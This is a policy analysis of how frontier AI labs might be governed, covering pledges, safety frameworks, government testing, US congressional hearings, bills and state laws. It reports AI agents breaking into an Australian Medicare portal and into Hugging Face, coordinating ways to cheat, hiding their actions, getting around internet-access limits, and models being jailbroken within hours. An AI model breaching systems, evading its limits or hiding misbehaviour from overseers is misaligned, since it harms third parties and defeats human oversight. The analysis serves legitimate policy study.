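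The plan has a clever answer to a common problem with sanctions, that each country would like the others to bear the cost. A country could lose its own certificate if its laws didn't provide for the trade bans, so governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules. Because the plan certifies countries, it also keeps international inspectors out of the labs, which should reassure governments that worry about industrial secrets. Countries with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

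Aviation already works a little like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards and audits states, but it can't ground a plane. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet the standards, and can bar the airlines of a country that fails. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards. Trager and colleagues also cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects.

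Aviation is an encouraging precedent partly because the United States helps enforce the rules, but in AI it might be the country that fails the audit. Trager and colleagues assumed, reasonably in 2023, that the leading AI states would already have begun to regulate their labs. If the United States stayed uncertified today, members would have to refuse goods made with the help of American AI. Few governments would go through with such a ban, because companies everywhere use American models to write software, and it would cover a vast range of products, including many from friendly countries.

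The scheme looks more useful against a small country that offers itself as a haven for labs. Trager and colleagues suggest that the scheme could start with a few countries and expand, and even a small group could make such a haven unattractive.

### Would the labs leave?

Labs may threaten to move or withhold their products if rules are strict, but the threat to move is less convincing. A market rule like the EU's applies wherever the seller is based, so moving wouldn't help a company that still wanted European customers. A lab might escape its home state's rules by moving, but it would need data centres on a similar scale, and most of the known computing power is in the United States. The US government could also block the export of the chips or the model.

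Withholding products is a more serious possibility, because companies have done it. In 2024 Meta withheld new Llama models that could process images from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 also shows how quickly a lab can withdraw a product.

But companies often comply with a government's rules to keep access to its market. When the EU adopted its privacy law in 2016, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft changed their policies to keep access to Europe, as Trager and colleagues recount, and the law influenced companies or governments in at least 120 countries. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made some changes, and restored it about a month later.

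Whether a company complies with a rule or leaves the market probably depends on how much the rule demands and how much the company sells there. Most labs would file incident reports to keep their European customers, but they would be much less willing to halt a training run worldwide to keep selling in one mid-sized country. A country that loses access to a company's product can still be harmed by what the company does elsewhere, because an AI agent can break into computers in countries where it isn't sold.

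### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, so it turned to the portal and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and created a small test file, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government documents released in November. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

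OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, but the company told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Officials read the email the next day, took the portal offline on 15 September and informed the prime minister's office on 19 September.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

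#### What international law offered

Australia could do little under international law against either OpenAI or the United States. Stoyanova explains that a private company's conduct counts as a state's when the company exercises governmental authority, or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the US government asked OpenAI to look up Australian medical spending.

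Australia could have argued that the United States failed to stop people on its territory from harming another country. The International Court of Justice recognised such a duty in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, but that duty concerns harm that a state knowingly allows. OpenAI itself seems to have missed the breach for weeks, so Australia would have found it hard to show that the American government knew.

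Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, another Council of Europe treaty, which requires members to make hacking a crime and help each other investigate it. But it covers only intentional access, and OpenAI says its models acted in ways the company did not intend. The AI convention wouldn't have helped, because it doesn't require a lab to warn a foreign government about an incident, and Australia hasn't signed it, though it helped draft it, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*.

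#### What Australia's parliament can do

Australia's parliament has more options, because OpenAI does business in the country. The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents and may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. It is also examining whether the breach broke existing law. The federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, so it is hard to apply to an autonomous agent. Parliament could make companies liable for what their agents do, regardless of what their staff intended.

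Parliament's power over foreign companies is limited, though. An Australian committee cannot compel a witness to come from California, and Sam Altman declined to appear before the inquiry and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The Australian government also wants American AI companies to invest in the country. A tough AI law could lead to another dispute with the US government, which had already criticised Australia's social media ban for children under 16, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

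#### What a reporting duty would have changed

If governments had agreed that labs must report a break-in within 72 hours of discovering it, Australia would have heard by 15 August at the latest, almost four weeks earlier than it did. Earlier notice would have helped because the vulnerability stayed open in the meantime, and somebody with worse intentions could have used it.

But 83 days passed between the break-in and the email, and up to 54 of them went by before OpenAI recorded the incident. A duty to report wouldn't have shortened the delay before OpenAI recorded it. The rule would have to make labs monitor their agents while they run. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors its agents during tests, and that it alerted New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours. The agreement would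 also need to name a contact in each government, since the warning took nine days to get from the public inbox to the prime minister's office.

OpenAI told the inquiry that it would support mandatory disclosure. The company was apologising at the time and had little choice, but its position suggests that a reporting duty wouldn't drive it out of the Australian market.

Australia may be able to get such a duty on its own. It is a rich country and an American ally, and OpenAI sent a senior executive there to apologise. The company has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and many governments would struggle to get the attention Australia did. An international agreement would help those governments most, because it could entitle them to a warning even if their countries had few customers to offer. But the United States would still have to put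 the duty into American law to make it legally binding on OpenAI at home.

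## What have voluntary pledges obtained from the labs?

Companies sign voluntary pledges themselves, so a pledge can reach them without most of the steps a treaty requires. Since 2023 the leading labs have made several pledges at the request of the White House, the G7 and the hosts of AI summits. Most of these labs now publish a safety framework, and government testers get access to some models before release. The labs have been much less willing to promise to stop development, or to let an outsider decide when they should.

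### The promises, from Bletchley to New Delhi

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. These included red-teaming (having people attack the models to find dangerous behaviour), protecting the models' trained parameters from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

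Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories, according to MeriTalk, and they included the United States and China. They acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together, but the declaration imposed no duties on companies. Four developers separately agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

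The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more. Ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on cooperation (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Twenty-seven countries and the EU also said they would try to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI before the following summit (Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*). China signed neither document. Shared thresholds would have given governments a common standard for when a model is too dangerous, but each lab still sets its own thresholds.

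Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and the number later rose to twenty, including three from China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to state the thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable, how it would keep a model below them, and what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not reduce the risks enough, the company would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all".

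This is a remarkable pledge for a business to sign, but the company sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate". No government or institution is responsible for checking. The company can also revise its approach if it explains the reasons publicly.

Seventeen Chinese developers made similar promises in a separate scheme, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). The Chinese government became a signatory again at the Paris summit, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

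All three governments signed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, as did Russia and Iran. The declaration is non-binding and has seven themes, including access to AI resources, economic growth and training. Only one, "secure and trusted AI", is mainly about safety. The American delegation argued at the summit for "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Some of these governments would probably not have signed a text that made real demands on frontier labs.

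The G7 has tried regular reporting instead. In 2023, it agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI, as part of the "Hiroshima process" that Japan began as that year's chair. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes it easier to compare companies and to notice when one changes its answers. But taking part is optional, and no inspector visits a company to check its answers.

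### Did the companies do what they signed?

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework by late 2025. Eight had not, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six of the eight: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Going by the list of signatories, the other two are IBM and Samsung. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no full framework in the summer of 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

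All the best-known American labs published frameworks, so compliance was highest among the companies that mattered most. But some of them had frameworks before Seoul and might have kept publishing them without the pledge.

The White House commitments were broader, and Wang and colleagues tested them in more detail. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

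A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against spies, and most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything. Some of the eleven also build few models of their own. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each promise six months after making it, partly to show whether they did anything they wouldn't have done without it. This is the hardest thing to establish about any pledge, and the existing scores don't show it.

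#### What is in the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") earned more than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

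These low scores don't mean companies broke four-fifths of their Seoul promises. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, and nuclear operators had decades to develop the practices the researchers looked for. The study also assesses only the written frameworks, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

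The study is more persuasive where it compares companies. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so lack of knowledge can't explain all of the gap. Ten of the twelve frameworks have at least a moderately clear procedure for deciding whether a model may go ahead. But none includes a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and the median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6%.

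Some frameworks became weaker after publication. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to external testing of its safeguards, but the final version in August only allowed for the possibility. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's specific danger thresholds for hacking ability, and that the final version no longer contained them. xAI had also released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised in its framework.

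Google DeepMind made its warning level for AI that speeds up AI research vaguer. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The later version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which leaves the company much more room to argue about whether a model qualifies. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though under the Seoul text companies may make revisions only if they explain them publicly.

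In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on their policies, research and conduct. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a C- for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, because the businesses that use them add their own safeguards. The index's most important factual claim is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Readers who distrust the grades can check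 that claim against the companies' own documents.

### What government testers can and cannot do

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release under voluntary agreements, which is the closest the pledges come to inspection. Their staff check whether a model can, for example, help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether a determined user can get around its safeguards. They tell the lab what they find, so it can fix problems before release.

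Testers' access to models has improved since the poor start in 2024. By the end of that year, British and American testers had jointly examined one new model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release, and three more American companies joined CAISI's scheme in 2026. The testers can find weaknesses that a company's own staff missed, and the company has a commercial reason to listen, since a public failure would hurt it more than a short delay.

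Neither the British institute nor CAISI can stop a release, though. The institute isn't a regulator, and a lab may publish a model regardless of the test results. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used an export control.

Outsiders also can't tell what the labs agreed to under the American arrangement, or whether they have done it, because the administration kept the framework for its June review scheme confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president in September to publish it.

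### Promising to pause, and pausing

Anthropic used to have the best-known pause pledge. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, covered training as well as release.

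Anthropic removed the unilateral pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. But thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has given up on hard commitments and will now rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

The old pledge was never quite as firm as many people believed. Stelling and colleagues found a clause in the previous version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. But a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

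This damages the case for voluntary pledges. Anthropic has the highest score in both Stelling's study and the Future of Life Institute's index, and it had built much of its reputation on this promise, yet it could withdraw the promise by publishing a new document. It did at least explain its decision at length. The Seoul commitments require such explanations, and Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

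Later that year, though, OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their training. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. In September it stopped more of its training after another agent got around the limits on its internet access. Anthropic, whose models had also reached outside systems, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

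In the spring, Anthropic had also held back Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, giving access to only about 40 technology firms and selected institutions. UN Today points out that the company gave up revenue by doing so, but objects that a private company made the decision without any government mandate or international oversight.

These sacrifices are evidence against the view that a lab will slow down only if a law forces it to. But the training pauses came after the companies' own systems had broken into other people's computers, when carrying on as normal would have been hard to defend. Each company also chose what to stop and when to start again. No lab has yet stopped for a year because a model was too dangerous to build, which would be a much larger sacrifice than pausing for a few weeks to repair a test environment.

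### Are the labs trapped in a race?

The labs say they can't slow down for long on their own. A company that stops may lose customers, investors and staff, while a less careful rival builds the same model a few months later. The public then faces the same danger, and the careful company has less influence over what happens next. If every lab slowed down together, none would fall behind the others.

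In September 2026 Dario Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that outside evaluators should work inside the labs, companies should coordinate how fast they advance, and governments should cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also endorsed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

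The other two steps need partners. An agreement between competitors to delay their products could also run into antitrust law, so the companies would probably want a government's approval before signing. Governments are slow, and Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

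Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that the AI race results from choices the companies have made and "is not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

The frameworks give him some support, because several companies' rules take competitors into account. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so a Meta model could fall below it because a rival's model is equally dangerous. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies compare themselves with each other, one company's lower standard can become an excuse for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors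 carry on regardless.

The labs are probably right that a long pause by one company would achieve little, since at least two or three others could take its place. But competition doesn't excuse everything they do. A lab that can hold back its best model for months can also let its evaluators publish freely, and competition didn't force xAI to leave out its test results. Companies could take many of the measures in Stelling's study, such as appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor, without slowing down much.

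Bengio and Amodei both want common rules eventually, but they disagree about who is responsible until those rules exist. If Bengio is right, the company that makes a reckless release is to blame for it, but if the labs are trapped in a race, the governments that failed to stop the race share the blame.

### The White House accord

The American government's answer to the calls for common rules was another pledge. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general.)

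Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, especially for abilities related to hacking and to biological and chemical weapons, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text.

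The accord improves on the Seoul commitments in some ways. All the signatories accept an outside auditor, which few of the frameworks in Stelling's study clearly provided for, and the controls explicitly cover training. But the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the text doesn't mention reports to the government or the public. No Chinese lab or foreign government signed.

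The accord isn't law, and Trump said that it has "moral force" but can't be enforced in court, according to InfoCity's *Дональд Трамп и главы IT-гигантов США подписали соглашение о контроле над ИИ* (2026). He has described the approach as "self-policing". Existing law may still give the accord some weight, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a false claim about an audit might count as deception. But that wouldn't penalize a company for having poor controls if it was honest about them.

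At a follow-up meeting on 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Few earlier pledges had deadlines this specific. Outsiders should at least be able to find out whether each company has hired an auditor, though it will be harder to tell how much the auditor is allowed to see.

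Pledges can also become law. Anthropic's first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and thezvi credits it with inspiring the requirements for such frameworks in California and New York. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law could reward vague promises, since a company can't easily violate a framework that says only what it "may" do. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which would be largely up to Congress.

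## What has the US Congress been told about superintelligence, and what has it done?

Most frontier labs are based in the United States, so Congress can bind them directly by law, which no UN body can do. Since 2023, lab executives, leading scientists and former employees have told Congress that AI may soon outperform people at nearly everything, and that nobody knows how to keep such systems under control. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law restricting how the labs train or release their models. The Republican majority mostly promoted AI development, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The best-known AI law of those years, the Take It Down Act of 2025, covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes.

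### What a committee can do

Most witnesses testify to Congress at a committee's invitation. If they refuse, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Congress can hold anyone who defies a subpoena in contempt and ask the Justice Department to prosecute. Committees often put witnesses under oath, though lying to Congress is a crime even without one. A House subcommittee put a Google vice-president under oath in June 2026, in a hearing transcribed in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

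At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, Congress's investigative arm, the Government Accountability Office, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four at first refused dangerous requests, but within 12 hours each had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok*. OpenAI replied that the investigators had used an older model. The investigators didn't need the companies' help to test products already on sale, but they couldn't have tested an unreleased model in the same way.

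The majority party controls most of these powers. In August 2026, House Democrats wanted to question AI chief executives under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). The Democrats sent a letter instead, asking, among other things, whether an OpenAI model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints.

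Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was in a stronger position because he chairs a subcommittee. On 9 September he opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and asked OpenAI for documents by 1 October. He also invited Sam Altman to a hearing on 30 September, but Altman declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A week before the hearing, Altman had accepted an invitation to address the Security Council. Hawley had also relied on an invitation, although the Senate, unlike the Council, could have compelled Altman to appear.

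Outsiders have seen only part of what happened. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They mainly studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and did not establish when the company learned of it. Hawley claims that OpenAI knew the agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. A committee can demand internal messages, which could show whether he is right.

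Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident, and they want a federal body that can compel evidence. Some agencies have that power but lack the expertise. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

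A committee hearing obliges a lab only to answer the committee. For Congress to require labs to change how they train models, both chambers must pass the same bill, and the president must sign it or Congress must override his veto.

### The warnings of 2023 to 2025

Altman first testified in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He also said government intervention "will be critical" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*).

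He mainly wanted a federal agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licence of any company that broke safety standards. According to GeekWire, he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train such models, including his own. He also hoped the United States would lead on international rules, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Critics suspected that licences would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

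The law firm Pillsbury names three Democrats and a Republican, Lindsey Graham, who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Fortune (2023) reported that Hawley called the hearing "a critical first step towards understanding what Congress should do". Congress has not created the agency.

In July 2023 the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Amodei thought AI could enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack within two or three years. He asked for tighter security around chips and models, mandatory testing of new models, and money to develop better ways of measuring what models can do. The United States could do all of this on its own.

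Bengio said human-level AI might be only years or decades away, much sooner than he had once believed. Of the three, he put the most emphasis on international action. Besides national regulation, he wanted countries to coordinate their rules and set up secure laboratories, under multilateral oversight, to research defences against rogue AI.

Russell warned that people might lose control of machines more capable than themselves. He asked for a regulator that could take unsafe systems off the market, and for a compulsory shutdown of any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three years later, American law still did not require such a shutdown.

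By September 2024, committees were also hearing from people who had left the labs, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, recalled Altman's assurances about safeguards and said the companies were now cutting corners in a "gold rush". He feared that Congress would repeat the mistake it had made with social media (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). He and Hawley had already drafted a framework for regulating AI, but it didn't become law either.

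The industry's message changed in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how close its models were to American ones. In May, when a senator asked about European-style rules, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" for the United States to require government approval in advance. This is hard to reconcile with the licensing agency he had proposed two years earlier.

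In June 2025, the House committee on competition with China heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He expected extremely powerful AI by about the end of 2026 and wanted the United States to build it before China did. He also warned about models that deceive or resist the people in charge. He proposed national measures, including tighter export controls on chips and more federal testing. Another witness, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, distinguished the ordinary race for commercial and military advantage from a race to superintelligence, which he thought might have no winner.

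Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* was "cautiously optimistic" that politicians were starting to understand artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most tasks. But the main fight over AI in Congress that week was about whether to stop the states from regulating it.

### The hearing of 30 September 2026

Hawley's hearing examined a recent attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a test of hacking ability. Around 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they worked out ways to cheat, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Painter said the agents spent days trying to hide what they had done. He asked the government and the companies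 to publish more about what models can do, how well the safeguards work and what has gone wrong.

The broadest warning came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). People would then oversee a lab much as a board oversees a company, but the employees would all be AIs, and the board would rely on them to explain what was happening. He fears that AIs could hide their misbehaviour, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and are getting better at hacking.

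He asked the US government for two things. The first was much more transparency. He compared METR's six-day visit to being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one death and forbidden to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

Kokotajlo's second proposal was to limit the share of compute that labs use for AI research. By the estimates he cites, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs this way. He suggested 10%, which would leave more for customers and safety work. The limit would cover training and internal use, but a lab could describe the same work as product development, so someone would need to see how it uses its machines. Kokotajlo says progress towards automated research should visibly slow if labs keep to the limit, though most of the data to show that would come from the labs.

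Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, wanted independent evaluators to work inside the labs throughout development. He also wanted companies to preserve each model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far away models were from reasoning in a form people couldn't follow, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model do this the year before.

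American hacking laws, like Australia's, can be hard to apply to an AI agent because they may require proof of intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, proposed strict liability, under which a developer would pay for serious damage even if nobody could prove carelessness. Hawley announced a narrower bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

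Liability would give labs a good reason to prevent another break-in. It would do much less to prevent the disaster Kokotajlo describes, because there might be no survivors to bring a lawsuit, and no company could pay for the damage.

The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

### The same senators, two fears

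Many members of Congress worry both that China will overtake the United States in AI and that people will lose control of the technology. Concern about China is a reason to help American labs move faster and keep advanced chips out of China, while concern about losing control is a reason to inspect the labs, make them liable, or slow them down.

China was the main concern at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on AI in June 2026. The hearing's title included the phrase "American Dominance". Jim Banks, a Republican, said no contest mattered more for the country's future (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). The committee's chairman and its leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, agreed that the US needed to limit China's access to American technology. Members promoted several bipartisan chip bills (IANS, 2026, *AI race with China takes centre stage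 in US Senate hearing*). The witness from the AI Now Institute (2026) spoke mostly about the danger to the American economy, whether or not AI investment turns out to be a bubble.

Senators at Hawley's hearing worried about both the dangers of AI and falling behind China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China didn't do the same. Joni Ernst, a Republican, acknowledged the dangers but doubted that China would pause if America did. Gallego found it hard to believe that China wouldn't, given how heavily its government censors the internet. He asked why that government would let rogue agents loose in an economy and society it controls so closely.

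Gallego has a point about China's interest in control, though a government that strictly censors its citizens can still take risks with military or commercial research. The worry Peters and Ernst share is a good reason to want an agreement with China, but the witnesses mainly asked for American measures.

Lawmakers can support some remedies without choosing between keeping the American lead and slowing down for caution. A lab can report a break-in without slowing its research, and chip controls can appeal to people on both sides because a longer American lead would leave more time for caution. A limit on training would require lawmakers to choose, and Congress has found that kind of rule hardest to discuss.

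### The bills in Congress

Members have nonetheless written far-reaching bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main ones.

Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, and by November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require incident reports, independent audits and regular safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". As written, the bill comes close to meeting all four conditions for effective governance. The word "imminent" may be its weak point, because an official would have to recognise the danger shortly before it happened.

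The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a model did something dangerous that its developer hadn't intended. A switch is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time, and OpenAI seems not to have noticed for weeks that its agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal.

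The furthest-reaching proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the abilities to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission, and current models have shown both. Unless a model had to meet several criteria at once, the ban could cover products people already use.

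Other bills would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have one in the Senate, and Representative Lori Trahan has drafted another for the House. Hawley and Blumenthal also want the Department of Energy to test advanced models for risks such as loss of control.

### State laws and pre-emption

The states have moved faster than Congress. California's frontier law, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework. All must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The 2025 text defines them narrowly. For example, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not have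 to be reported unless another part of the definition covers it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which is very little for a company that spends billions on data centres. AI laws in states including New York and Illinois will probably continue to set the minimum requirements for companies, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

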